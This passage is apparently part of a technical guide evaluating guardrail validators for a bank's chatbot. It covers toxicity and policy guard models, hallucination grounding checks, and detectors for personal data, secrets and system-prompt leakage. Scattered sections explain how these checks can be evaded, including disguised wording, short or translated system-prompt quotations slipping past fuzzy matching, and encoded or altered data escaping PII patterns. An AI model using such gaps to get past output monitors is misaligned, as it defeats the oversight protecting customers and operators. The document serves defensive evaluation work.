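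The Hub describes the validators for two guard models, Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, as checking prompts against a policy that the developer specifies. Llama Guard also lists the policies that a text violates. However, *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) classes Llama Guard among the models with fixed safety categories, so Llama Guard may still be unreliable for judging remarks about Northbank.

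Restrict To Topic checks that a text keeps to the valid topics in the developer's lists of valid and invalid ones. The bank might allow accounts and cards but forbid investments, to keep the assistant from giving investment advice. But "I can't advise you on investments" is also about investments, so a topic test could reject a refusal that follows the policy.

Guardrails AI also offers an LLM-based toxicity check, Toxic Language LLM. It covers the same seven categories with the same default threshold, but uses Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the judge unless the developer picks another model. With the default model, the bank needs an Anthropic key, pays for each check and sends its customers' replies to one more company.

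### Cost, speed and explanations

| Validator | Cost and speed | Explanation available | Typical false positive | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban List | Very cheap and fast | The matching word | A harmless word with similar spelling | A paraphrase |
| Competitor Check | Cheap, more if it runs a model | The name it found | A neutral mention | Criticism that names nobody |
| Toxic Language | A small model, usually well under a second | A score for each label | A quoted insult | A polite but unfair remark |
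| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | A large model, around a second | The category or policy | A harmless text with alarming words | A rule outside its categories |
| LLM Critic | A call to a language model, often several seconds | A score and, on request, a reason | A neutral remark under a vague criterion | A false claim it cannot check |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues timed several guard models on four A100 GPUs. Llama Guard 3 took 0.83 seconds on average and ShieldGemma 1.32. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy as input and generates written reasoning before its answer, took 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning effort and 63 at its highest, which is probably longer than a customer would wait for a reply.

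Written reasoning takes time because the model has to generate every word. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) first trains a guard model to write out its reasoning, then gradually replaces the text with six internal steps in which the model feeds its own intermediate numbers back into itself. On ten tests of prompts and replies, this model was about as accurate as GuardReasoner, a guard that writes its reasoning, and it ran 12.9 times faster with 22.4 times fewer tokens. However, developers can no longer read an explanation. If the bank has to justify a blocked reply to a customer or a regulator, it may prefer the slower model, although the reason a model writes is not always what determined its verdict.

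Accuracy figures for guard models are hard to compare. On prompts from the HarmBench safety benchmark, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, out of 100) of 84.2 in the AdaGuard paper but 98.9 in the paper by Sai and colleagues. The papers may differ in how they average F1 or prepare the test. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guard models, so a bank choosing between two of them should run both on its own replies.

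### Three replies that look like violations

Suppose Maria Lopez complains that a cashier insulted her, and the assistant answers: "I am sorry that our cashier called you an idiot. I have recorded your complaint." If "idiot" is on the ban list, Ban List fails the reply. Toxic Language may also fail it because of the insult. Its sentence-level fix would then delete the apology and keep the line about the complaint. A judge can recognize that the assistant is reporting the insult, if its criterion is "the reply insults the customer" rather than "the reply contains insulting words".

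Another customer asks whether depositing the cash from a car sale counts as money laundering. The assistant says it doesn't, and explains that laundering means hiding the source of criminal money. The reply isn't rude, so a toxicity classifier should pass it. A ban list containing "money laundering" would block it, and a guard model with a category for financial crime might do the same. Banning the phrase would mostly block answers to people trying to obey the law, even though it would be a natural precaution for a bank.

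A third customer asks how to move an account from Northbank, and the assistant writes, "We can transfer your Northbank payments within seven days." Competitor Check fails this reply, and a more accurate detector would fail it too, because the rule is wrong for this case. The bank could put the customer's question in the metadata and write a custom validator that allows any competitor the customer has already named. That exemption would also let through "Northbank treats its customers badly", so the bank might send only the exempted replies to an LLM judge. Most replies would then avoid the delay and expense of a judge.

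People who want to evade a policy validator can also disguise the wording or coax the model into phrasing that the validator doesn't recognize.

### Evidence on alarming words

The question about money laundering resembles the prompts used to test several classifiers in *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026). Of the 607 Chinese prompts in the test set, 238 were legitimate questions about law and compliance and 369 were violations. One of the paper's examples is the question of whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal code. Two annotators labeled each prompt, and a senior reviewer resolved their disagreements.

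| Classifier | Legitimate questions flagged, of 238 | Violations missed, of 369 |
|---|---|---|
| Laya, 322 million parameters, without training for the task | 85 (35.7%) | 57 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 14 (5.9%) | 14 |
| Laya after training for the task | 1 (0.4%) | 6 |

A larger, 8-billion-parameter model did even worse without training, flagging 215 of the 238 legitimate questions. Chen attributes this to the model encoding the prompt and the safety criteria separately, so that it cannot relate individual words in one to words in the other. The simpler word-frequency classifier made far fewer errors than either untrained model, which suggests that suitable training examples mattered more than model size.

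To find out what caused the false positives, Chen kept the alarming words in a prompt and varied the phrases that marked it as a question about the law. The untrained Laya's estimated probability of a violation stayed above 0.88, which showed that the estimate was based mainly on vocabulary, much as a ban list is. After training, the estimate fell to 0.003 for legitimate questions and remained at 0.992 for attacks.

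The training also lowered Laya's accuracy on a general Chinese safety benchmark of 2,100 questions, from 60.3% to 56.8% overall and from 55.3% to 46.7% on offensive language. Chen reversed the loss by mixing 458 general safety examples into the training data, which raised overall accuracy to 65.1%. A bank that trained a classifier only on its own compliance questions might likewise make it worse at catching abuse.

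These results apply only partly to the bank's replies. Chen tested Chinese prompts before they reached a model and chose legitimate questions that were easy to mistake for violations, so 35.7% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. Unlike a prompt, a reply may repeat the alarming words without the question that showed they were innocent, or it may add an explanation that makes its purpose clearer. The tendency to react to vocabulary probably applies to outputs too, but the bank would have to measure its own rate, which could be higher or lower.

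Laya is a decision model, a new type of product that chooses among fixed answers and assigns probabilities to them without writing text. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, lists recent examples from TypeSafe, Perplexity, Cloudflare and OpenAI, and warns that developers often keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking that it suits their task. Cyril (2026), in *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, compares TypeSafe's model, Jev, with Red Hat's existing guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency. Decision models could give the bank much of the flexibility of an LLM judge at a speed closer to a classifier's. Chen's false positives are a reason to include legal questions when comparing these models with other guardrails, since a model that does well on ordinary messages may still block most legal questions.

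### Policies that change

A trained classifier has to learn a new rule from new examples, which is awkward if a bank revises its policies every month. Kazemi Rad and colleagues at the bank Capital One built AdaGuard to avoid this. The model takes a message and a list of written policies and classifies the message as complying with or violating each one. It also estimates how difficult each policy is to apply to the message and writes out its reasoning only for the difficult ones.

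AdaGuard was tested on unfamiliar rules, using 20 categories of input set aside before the training policies were generated. On this test set, it had an F1 score of 88.2, against 73.7 for Llama Guard 3 and 71.2 for ShieldGemma. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with 26 billion parameters, scored 88.8 without any special training as a guard. AdaGuard's main advantage over Gemma 4 is its smaller size, since the version tested was built on a model of about 4 billion parameters. It was slower in this test, averaging 7.5 seconds against 3.9 for Gemma 4.

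More reasoning did not always help. Near the end of training, in the cases where AdaGuard chose to reason, the reasoning corrected about 23% of verdicts and turned about 17% from right to wrong. The gpt-oss-safeguard model scored lower the longer it reasoned, falling from 86.7 at low effort to 77.7 at high effort. A developer considering higher reasoning effort for a judge that misapplies a policy therefore has reason to test the change first.

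AdaGuard was also tested on inputs, using policies written by a language model. Kazemi Rad and colleagues say they have not fully tested the model on poorly specified policies, so it is unclear how it would handle "do not disparage competitors", the kind of rule real departments write.

### Language and facts outside the text

The Hub's language filter lists only English. Maria Lopez might prefer to write in Spanish, and a validator that works on English replies could behave differently on Spanish ones. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai that found such differences. Native speakers evaluated answers to 120 pairs of scenarios about refugees and asylum, in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. The team turned recurring failures, such as unsafe referrals and missing disclaimers, into written policies in English and Farsi. When the team tested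 guard models with these policies, the scores differed between the English and Farsi versions of the same policy.

In the same tests, the guard models often approved claims they could not verify, a problem that better translation would not solve. Some policies required an answer to be factual and usable, but the models received only the text and could not check whether an aid organization existed or a law was still in force.

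Mozilla.ai then built a judge that could search the web, and 35 conference participants compared it with a judge that had no tools, using scenarios and policies they chose themselves. The two agreed on 90% of verdicts. This figure doesn't show whether searching affects accuracy, because it measures only how often the verdicts matched, and some judges hardly searched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 4.1 tool calls per run and GPT-5 Nano only 0.2. In one case, the search confirmed the claims in an answer about asylum and raised its score. In another, it found an error and lowered the verdict from pass to borderline.

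The bank has the same difficulty with a rule such as "do not make false comparisons with competitors". A validator needs both banks' current fees to check "cheaper than Northbank's", but the reply gives only one fee, and that fee is wrong.

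## Validators for hallucinations

Most hallucination validators compare a reply with a source text that the application supplies, such as the bank's tariff sheet. They suit retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches documents and puts the relevant passages in the prompt.

### True, supported and relevant

Guardrails AI's *Adding Provenance guardrails to the workflow* defines a hallucination as text that the input does not support, whereas in everyday use the word means a falsehood that a model has made up. Text that a source supports is called grounded, whether or not the source is true. A reply can therefore be true but not grounded, or grounded but false, and a reply that is both true and grounded may still not answer the user's question.

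Suppose a customer asks what the Gold account costs. The real fee is £6, and the current tariff sheet lists £6 for Gold and £3 for Silver.

| Reply | True | Supported by the source | Addresses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Gold account costs £6 a month." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The Gold account costs £4 a month." | No | No | Yes |
| The same £4 reply, checked against an old sheet that lists £4 | No | Yes | Yes |
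| "The Silver account costs £3 a month." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Our phone line is open on Sundays." | Yes | No | No |

Most runtime validators test only whether the source supports the reply. The Hub's three provenance validators, Provenance Embeddings, Provenance NLI and Provenance LLM, do this. Relevance needs a separate check, such as QA Relevance LLM Eval, which has the model judge whether its response was relevant to the prompt. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a service that scores each response separately for grounding and relevance. No validator can test truth in general, but the closest ones compare the text with a reference that someone has chosen to trust, such as Wikipedia or Google Maps.

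In an example from Guardrails AI's *Provenance Embeddings*, the validator checks the claim that Pluto is the farthest planet from the sun against three source sentences about the sun, and rejects it. According to a comment in the code, the claim is unsupported but not false, although astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet in 2006. The validator would reject the claim whether or not it was true, because none of the sources mentions Pluto.

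### Embedding distance

Provenance Embeddings measures how close each sentence of the reply is to the source. Mohiuddin (2023), in *Reducing Hallucinations with Provenance Guardrails*, presented an early version under the name "provenance v0". The current one works like this:

1. The validator splits the source into passages.
2. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, or list of numbers.
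3. The validator splits the reply into sentences, and the same model converts each of them.
4. For each sentence, the validator finds the nearest passages and calculates the distance to them.
5. If the distance is below the threshold, the sentence counts as supported.

The distance between a sentence vector s and a passage vector p is

distance(s, p) = 1 − (s · p) / (|s| |p|)

The dot product s · p multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds the results, and |s| and |p| are the vectors' lengths. The distance is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

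This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones contain hundreds. Let the tariff sheet's line about the Gold account be (1, 0), the £6 sentence (0.96, 0.28) and the £4 sentence (0.936, 0.352). All three have length 1, so the distance from the tariff line is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 for the £6 sentence and 1 − 0.936 = 0.064 for the £4 sentence. Both pass at the validator's default threshold of 0.8 and at 0.2, the stricter value in Guardrails AI's example. A threshold of 0.05 would separate them but would also reject many correct paraphrases, because a harmless change of wording can move a vector as far as a change of digit.

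Real models produce similarly small distances. LangChain's *embedding distance* is 0.038 between "I shall go" and "I will go", and only 0.097 between "I shall go" and its opposite, "I shan't go".

Embedding models are particularly weak at distinguishing numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. They counted how often an embedding model placed the correct answer closer to the question. The 13 models averaged 54%, where guessing would give 50%. MiniLM-L6, a close relative of the model in Guardrails AI's example, scored 50.6%. Embedding similarity is therefore a poor way to check a fee, even though the bank's task is somewhat easier because the right fee matches the tariff sheet exactly and the model doesn't have to work out whether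 20 is more than 15.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested such methods on whole answers. Sinha set each threshold to catch about 95% of the hallucinations, then counted the correct answers that were also flagged. In one test, Sinha created hallucinations by swapping in answers to other questions. A score that combined embedding distance with two related measures caught 96% of them and flagged no correct answers. But on real errors by ChatGPT, embedding distance flagged every correct answer too. The swapped answers were far from the source because they were about a different subject, while ChatGPT's errors, like the £4 fee, stayed on the subject. Provenance Embeddings may therefore do well in a demonstration with sentences about Pluto and still miss the bank's most likely errors.

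### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text bears on another. A model trained for it reads a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In a provenance check, the premise is a source passage and the hypothesis is a piece of the reply:

1. The validator splits and embeds the source and the reply, as in the previous method.
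2. It uses the distances only to find the passage nearest to each piece of the reply.
3. The NLI model reads the passage and the piece together and returns a confidence.
4. The validator passes the piece if the confidence reaches a minimum.

The validator should pass "The Gold account costs £6 a month", which follows from the tariff sheet's line about the account, and fail the sentence that gives the price as £4, which contradicts that line.

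The default settings in Guardrails AI's *Provenance NLI* can cause mistakes. The minimum confidence is 0.3, which is low if the score is the probability of entailment. The model's input is limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. A tariff sheet is a table with few full stops, so code that splits text at sentence ends might treat the whole sheet as one passage. If the Gold account were near the bottom, its fee would fall outside the limit, and the validator might reject the correct figure of £6.

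The validator also uses only the nearest passage by default, which may be the wrong one. A comparable validator in the DeepLearning.AI lesson *Checking for hallucinations with natural language inference* retrieves the five most similar source sentences instead.

In the assistant's actual reply, the sentence with the fee also contains the comparison with Northbank. The tariff sheet doesn't list Northbank's fee, so it wouldn't entail that sentence even if the assistant's figure were corrected to £6. The model should reject the sentence, but the developer can't tell from the verdict which part was unsupported. Some systems therefore split each sentence into separate factual claims before checking them.

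In Sinha's test on ChatGPT errors, a general-purpose NLI model did no better than embeddings, and a combination of two NLI models flagged 57% of the correct answers. Sinha concludes that similarity and entailment scores cannot detect this kind of error. This conclusion may be too strong, because other results suggest that how a model is trained matters a good deal. Anulum, which sells a competing detector, lists a small entailment model called FactCG on its *Benchmarks* page at 77.2% on the benchmark LLM-AggreFact, level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly above GPT-4o.

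### An LLM judge

Provenance LLM replaces the NLI model with a general language model:

1. The validator retrieves the three passages nearest to a sentence.
2. It puts them and the sentence in a prompt and asks whether the passages support the sentence.
3. The judge answers "yes" or "no".
4. The validator passes the sentence on "yes" and fails it on "no".

A judge that has the tariff line in its prompt should answer "yes" for £6 and "no" for £4. Unlike an embedding comparison, it can also match amounts written differently, such as "six pounds" and "£6.00". According to Guardrails AI's *Provenance LLM*, the default judge is gpt-3.5-turbo, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, so the bank should choose a newer one. A judge from the same model family as the assistant may make the same mistakes.

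| Method | Likely verdict on £6 | Likely verdict on £4 | Typical cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Pass | Pass | The wrong detail barely changes the distance |
| NLI | Pass | Fail | The model reads the wrong passage, or only part of it |
| LLM judge | Pass | Fail | The judge misreads the passages or gives an unusable answer |

The judge in Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini, flagged 7% of the correct answers and caught 67% of the hallucinations. Sinha estimates that embeddings, with the threshold relaxed to catch the same share, would still have flagged about 78% of the correct answers. This difference is a reason to prefer a judge, despite its cost. NVIDIA appears to have made the same choice, since Provenance LLM is the only provenance validator among the ten that its *GuardrailsAI Integration* lists as built in.

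### Deleting what the source does not support

When the failure action is set to "fix", the provenance validators delete only the unsupported sentences. Guardrails AI's tutorial uses a long article about litter-training cats as the source. One test reply recommends rewarding cats with candy, and the embedding validator correctly removes that advice.

The validator does worse on another test reply in the tutorial. It deletes "Place the litterbox in a good spot, away from heavily trafficked and noisy areas", although the article recommends a quiet, low-traffic spot. It keeps a sentence that advises against confining the cat to one room, although the article suggests keeping a stray in a small room. When Guardrails AI ran the LLM version on the same text, the judge returned invalid answers. The validator treated the sentences with invalid answers as unsupported, and the final output was an empty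 string. The tutorial still describes the two validators' outputs as similar.

A deletion can also change the meaning of the sentences that remain. Suppose the bank's Gold account includes travel insurance, its Silver account does not, and the assistant writes: "The Gold account costs £6 a month. The Silver account costs £4. It has no travel insurance." Silver really costs £3, so the validator deletes the second sentence. The customer then reads: "The Gold account costs £6 a month. It has no travel insurance." The last sentence is now false because "it" refers to Gold instead of Silver. The guard does not check the result of a plain fix, so the new error reaches the customer.

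*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) measured how much text this kind of repair removes. It used RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which human annotators marked the passages that the source did not support. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers, and a second model checked each claim in those answers against the source. Deleting the claims that failed left 64.3% of the text on average. Rewriting them, with deletion as a last resort, left 80.1%, but three LLM judges all flagged more unsupported content in the rewritten answers than in the shortened ones.

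Much of the deleted text was probably sound. Of the 2,584 flagged claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, only 1,035 overlapped a marked passage, a precision of 40%. Recall was 86%. One flagged claim was that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date, and deleting the claim removed both.

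The pipeline also edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that the detector had flagged but annotators had considered clean. The detector did not flag the other 1,581 clean answers, so the pipeline edited about 8% of all clean answers. Nobody assessed whether the edited answers were still useful. The LLM judges were also unreliable, and the best of them recognized only about a quarter of the 176 clean answers as clean.

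Deletion is rarely a good choice for a short reply like the bank's. The validator would remove the sentence with the fee. If the phone number isn't on the tariff sheet, it would also remove "Call us on 020 7946 0018", and Maria Lopez would receive nothing. It would be better to raise an exception and answer from the tariff database.

### The 2025 index

Guardrails AI compared several hallucination detectors in a benchmark that it announced on February 12, 2025, in Guardrails AI's *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025). The results in Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* are now mainly of historical interest:

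| Developer | Detector | F1 | Latency in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails AI | ProvenanceLLM | 0.7662 | 4.2651 |
| Bespoke Labs | MiniCheck | 0.7516 | 0.6898 |
| Microsoft | Detect Groundedness | 0.6478 | 0.5270 |
| Vectara | Hallucination Evaluation Model | 0.6318 | 0.5537 |
| Google | Grounded Generation | 0.4961 | Not given |

The original table labels the scores only "Metric" and gives the latencies in milliseconds. The chart on Guardrails AI's overview page labels the scores F1 and gives the latencies in seconds. The latencies must be in seconds, because Guardrails AI's companion table for jailbreak detection lists Claude 3 Haiku at "1.8267 ms", which is far too fast for a call to a remote language model.

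The hallucination page lists 693 error samples of seven types. The largest group, with 128 samples, is wrong names or things that conflict with the source. The scores are hard to interpret because F1 depends on the share of correct samples, which the page does not give. If half of the samples had been correct, code that rejected everything would have scored 0.67, higher than three of the five products.

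Guardrails AI compiled the index and ranked its own product first. It also named a validator from its Hub the best in each of the other five categories. ProvenanceLLM scored about 0.015 higher than MiniCheck but took six times as long, so a developer in 2025 could reasonably have chosen MiniCheck.

### Where grounding detectors stand in 2026

More recent tests show that the best detectors still make many mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. On 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, three of the six judges tied at about 82.6% balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of bad answers flagged and good answers passed).

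The three made very different errors. The last two columns of this table apply their error rates to 1,000 hypothetical replies from the bank, 20 of them unsupported:

| Judge | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 14 | 31 |
| TypeSafe's Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 16 | 141 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 19 | 282 |

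The bank might accept 282 false alarms to catch five more errors if each false alarm only sends the customer to a standard answer from the tariff database, but probably not if each one goes to a member of staff. Judging all 2,675 answers cost $0.09 with Decider, at an average of 0.34 seconds per call, and $10.97 with GPT-6 Sol, at 2.0 seconds per call. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict without an explanation, so it might perform differently if it could reason in writing first.

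Training a small model to detect hallucinations can make it much better at the task. *SIRIN* (2026) reports AUROC, the probability, given here as a percentage, that a detector rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one. Training raised the scores of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, from between 64 and 79 on RAGTruth's three tasks to between 92 and 94. DeBERTa, a smaller model of the kind often used for NLI, scored 82 on question answering after training but only 49 on text written from structured data, which is no better than chance. A tariff sheet is structured data, so the bank should test a detector on its own fee questions before relying on an overall score.

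Even with a good AUROC, the developer still has to choose a threshold, and one value may not suit every task. In a study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the same threshold flagged 34.3% of the claims in summaries and 49.6% of the claims in answers to questions. Training can also fail. The researchers trained detectors of two sizes five times each, and one run at each size produced no usable output.

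The answers in RAGTruth come from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are several generations old. Current models may make subtler errors, so these benchmark scores may not apply to them. The labels are also sometimes wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) reports a human review of both the original labels and the verdicts of language models, and concludes that fixed benchmarks are of limited use for this task. Label errors may therefore account for some of the remaining 17 points. Even so, no judge in the test by Liu and colleagues combined few misses with few false alarms.

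### Hard cases for a grounding check

**The source is false.** If the bank forgets to replace last year's tariff sheet, which lists a £4 fee, a good grounding validator will pass a reply that says £4 and reject one that gives the current fee. A more accurate validator would enforce the old fee more consistently. The remedy is to control the documents, for example by giving each tariff sheet an expiry date and recording which version the validator used.

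A correct claim can depend on two passages. "Gold costs £3 a month more than Silver" follows only from both fees together, so an NLI validator that reads one passage at a time should reject it. A judge given three passages can assess it correctly if the search finds both fees. An embedding-distance check would probably pass the claim, but it would also pass the incorrect "£5 a month more".

Guardrails AI's example has the same structure. The validator is meant to pass a sentence that calls the sun a star and gives the directions in which it rises and sets, but the two facts are in different sources. Amazon Bedrock avoids the problem by evaluating all the sources in a request together, up to 100,000 characters. A tariff sheet is short enough for the bank to give the judge the whole document.

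**The reply is correct, but the source omits the fact.** Cloud APIM's *Faithfulness (Hallucination detection)* gives the example of a source that contains the Eiffel Tower's location and date but not its height. An answer that includes all three facts scores 2/3, because the source supports only two of them. With a threshold of 0.8, the validator blocks the whole answer, even though the height it gives, 330 meters, is correct. The bank could reduce such errors by adding to the sources a page of standard facts, including its phone number and opening hours.

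Scoring by the share of supported statements can also hide a serious error. A reply with nine correct statements and one wrong fee would score 0.9 and pass. Sinha's NLI score avoids this by using the least supported sentence, so one unsupported sentence is enough to fail the reply.

**There is no source.** Guardrails AI says Provenance Embeddings and Provenance LLM are not intended for general question answering without a source. Wiki Provenance can check a claim about the Eiffel Tower against Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is unlikely to list the bank's fees. A judge can also rely on what it learned in training. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, which used answers that contradicted well-known facts and provided no source, GPT-6 Sol reached 81.6% balanced accuracy. That result doesn't apply to the Gold account, because a fee that the bank changed last week cannot be in the judge's training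 data. If the application cannot find the tariff sheet, it should tell Maria Lopez that it can't confirm the fee.

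## Validators for leaks of personal data, secrets and system prompts

A leak happens when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it, so the same sentence can be a leak to one reader and harmless to another. For example, Maria Lopez may see her own account balance, but other customers may not see it. A validator that receives only the text cannot distinguish these cases, so most leak validators check whether the text resembles personal data, a password or the developer's instructions.

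| Reply shown to Maria Lopez | Looks like personal data | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello Maria Lopez." | Yes | No |
| "Call us on 020 7946 0018." | Yes | No |
| "The balance is £2,310." (another customer's) | No | Yes |
| "Tom Reed's account number is 00482913." | Yes | Yes |
| "The Gold account costs £6 a month." | No | No |

A detector that flags text that resembles personal data would be wrong about the first three replies. In one of Guardrails AI's examples, the developer asks a model to make up a person and an email address. Detect PII rejects the reply, although it reveals no real person's data.

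### Patterns, checksums and context: Presidio

Guardrails AI's *Detect PII* relies on Presidio, an open-source library from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* describes a set of recognizers, each responsible for one or more types of data. The analysis works roughly like this:

1. A language-processing model, by default from the library spaCy, splits the text into words, finds each word's dictionary form and marks the names of people and places. Such models rely partly on capital letters, so lower-casing the text beforehand can hide names from them.
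2. Other recognizers search for patterns, such as nine digits in a row. Each pattern has a starting score.
3. For some types, code checks whether a match is valid, for example with a checksum.
4. A context enhancer raises the score of a match if a related word appears nearby.
5. The analyzer returns the type, start position, end position and score of each match.

A checksum test rejects most random numbers. For payment cards, the code doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds up all the digits, and checks that the total is divisible by 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31, and Presidio would not report a card. The test removes about nine in ten random matches, but also any real card number in which the model got one digit wrong.

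Context matters most for weak patterns. Microsoft's *Example 6* builds a recognizer for American ZIP codes, which have five digits. Any five-digit number would match, so the pattern starts with a score of only 0.01. If the word "zip" appears nearby, the enhancer applies this rule:

new score = the larger of (old score + 0.35) and 0.4

The sum is 0.36, so the new score is 0.4. That may still be too low for the ZIP code to be reported. An example configuration from NVIDIA, whose NeMo Guardrails can also run Presidio, sets the threshold at 0.6. The default enhancer also compares only single words, so the bank would have to write its own enhancer to use "sort code", the British term for a branch number, as context.

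Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* defines an American bank account number as 8 to 17 digits. British account numbers, which have eight digits, happen to fit this pattern, and so does the bank's public phone number if the assistant writes it without spaces. The list has no entity type for an account balance. On the project's GitHub page, Microsoft warns that a driver's license could be any nine-digit number and that false detections remain even with context words.

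The bank can choose which types of personal data Detect PII looks for. Leaving out names and phone numbers would stop both false alarms in Maria Lopez's reply, but the validator would then miss Tom Reed's name. A custom validator could do better by running Presidio but ignoring the logged-in customer's name and the bank's own phone number, which the application would supply in the metadata.

### Open labels: GLiNER

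GLiNER is a family of small models that can look for types of data nobody defined in advance. The application sends the text with labels in plain words, such as "person" or "account balance". The model scores stretches of the text against each label and returns those above a threshold. Hsu and Berlin (2026) point out in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that popular versions process the labels again with every text, so longer and more detailed labels slow down every check.

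Guardrails AI's *Guardrails PII* validator combines Presidio with GLiNER, using a default threshold of 0.5 for most types. Its documented types closely follow Presidio's and don't include balances, so the bank would have to write its own validator to use a balance label. GLiNER might then find "£2,310" in the reply about another customer, but it would be just as likely to flag Maria Lopez's own balance, because the label doesn't specify whose balance it is.

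Results also depend on the GLiNER version. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a newer model, trained to detect personal data, that had a recall of 0.722 on legal texts and 0.681 on medical ones. Other GLiNER variants had recall between 0.308 and 0.431. The most cautious of them had the highest precision, but only about 0.5.

### Passwords and API keys

An API key is a string that a program sends to identify itself to a service. Anyone who obtains the key can usually use the service at the owner's expense. The bank's assistant might receive one if a database tool failed and returned an error message containing the tool's settings.

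Many keys are easy to recognize because their issuers start them with the same characters. Netwrix's *Built-in Patterns*, the manual for a data-security product, lists "AIza" for Google Cloud API keys and "ya29." for Google's access tokens. Its patterns match private keys by their standard header line and database logins by the form "Server=...;Password=...".

Guardrails AI's *Secrets Present* validator uses detect-secrets, a library of patterns for finding secrets, and replaces each match with asterisks. In Guardrails AI's example, it finds "password1234" and "sk-xhdfgtest" in a short piece of code. The password has no distinctive format, so the library probably detected it from the variable name, user_pwd. It might miss the same password in the sentence "Try password1234 instead."

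As with Detect PII, logging the error message would store the secrets in the log. If the key was in the prompt, the bank has already sent it to the model's supplier. Masking the output cannot undo that, so the bank should cancel the key and issue a new one.

### Fuzzy matching against the system prompt

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a developer gives the model before a conversation starts. The bank's might include its rule against naming Northbank, and publishing that rule would be embarrassing. Guardrails AI's *Detect System Prompt Leakage* (2026) compares the reply with this prompt using the text-matching library rapidfuzz. It gives the reply a score from 0 to 100 and fails any reply that scores above a threshold, which is 40 by default.

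The library's basic measure is

similarity = 100 × 2M / (a + b)

where a and b are the lengths of the two texts in characters, and M is the length of the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed.

Guardrails AI's example uses the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." The reply "I am a helpful assistant." fails and "Here is some safe output." passes. The leaked sentence scores 87 by the basic measure, since M is 23 and the lengths are 28 and 25. The safe sentence is unrelated to the prompt but scores 38, passing by only two points, because English sentences share many letters in the same order.

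A more serious problem is that the validator can miss a short quotation from a long prompt. Suppose the bank's prompt has 2,000 characters and the assistant replies with 200 of them, word for word. The score is 100 × 400 / 2,200, or about 18, so the validator passes the reply. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because a long prompt contains most short series of letters somewhere, and an unrelated reply of 200 characters could score almost as high. The library also offers a partial measure, which compares the shorter text with the best-matching stretch of the longer one and would score the quotation at 100. The bank should test the validator with a reply that quotes a single line of its prompt.

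Neither measure would catch a translation into Spanish or a loose summary of the rules. The prompt may also contain facts the assistant is supposed to repeat, such as the fee and the phone number, so a correct answer can resemble the prompt more than a leaked summary does. The validator puts its score in the metadata, so the bank can record the scores of ordinary replies before choosing a threshold.

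### From spans to placeholders

Presidio finds personal data with one component, the analyzer, and masks it with another, the anonymizer. If the analyzer detects both the name and the phone number in the bank's reply, it returns two spans, from 6 to 17 and from 91 to 104. The masking code then replaces each span with its type. It is simplest to work backwards from the end of the text. `<PERSON>` is three characters shorter than "Maria Lopez", so if the code replaced the name first, the phone number would no longer be at positions 91 to 104. The result is:

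"Hello `<PERSON>`, the Gold account costs £4 a month, cheaper than Northbank's. Call us on `<PHONE_NUMBER>`."

The validator has removed the two harmless details and kept the wrong fee and the forbidden name.

When a reply contains a leak, masking may not hide whose data it is. If a customer asks for Tom Reed's balance and the assistant answers "`<PERSON>` has £2,310", the customer already knows the name. Replies such as "Yes, he is overdrawn" contain nothing to mask.

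Other details can identify a person when combined. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) calls these quasi-identifiers and gives examples such as a city, a job title and a nationality. The reply "`<PERSON>`, the only dentist in the village, missed two payments" would still identify the customer to most of the neighbors. Masking the job would help here, but a validator that masked every job and city would make many ordinary replies useless.

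Masked or shortened data can also remain recognizable. Somebody who has seen the full number may recognize an account described as "ending 8473". Disguised data is even harder to match with a pattern. OpenAI's guardrails library, which extends Presidio, converts unusual versions of characters to standard ones before checking. It can also decode Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but its sample configuration turns this off.

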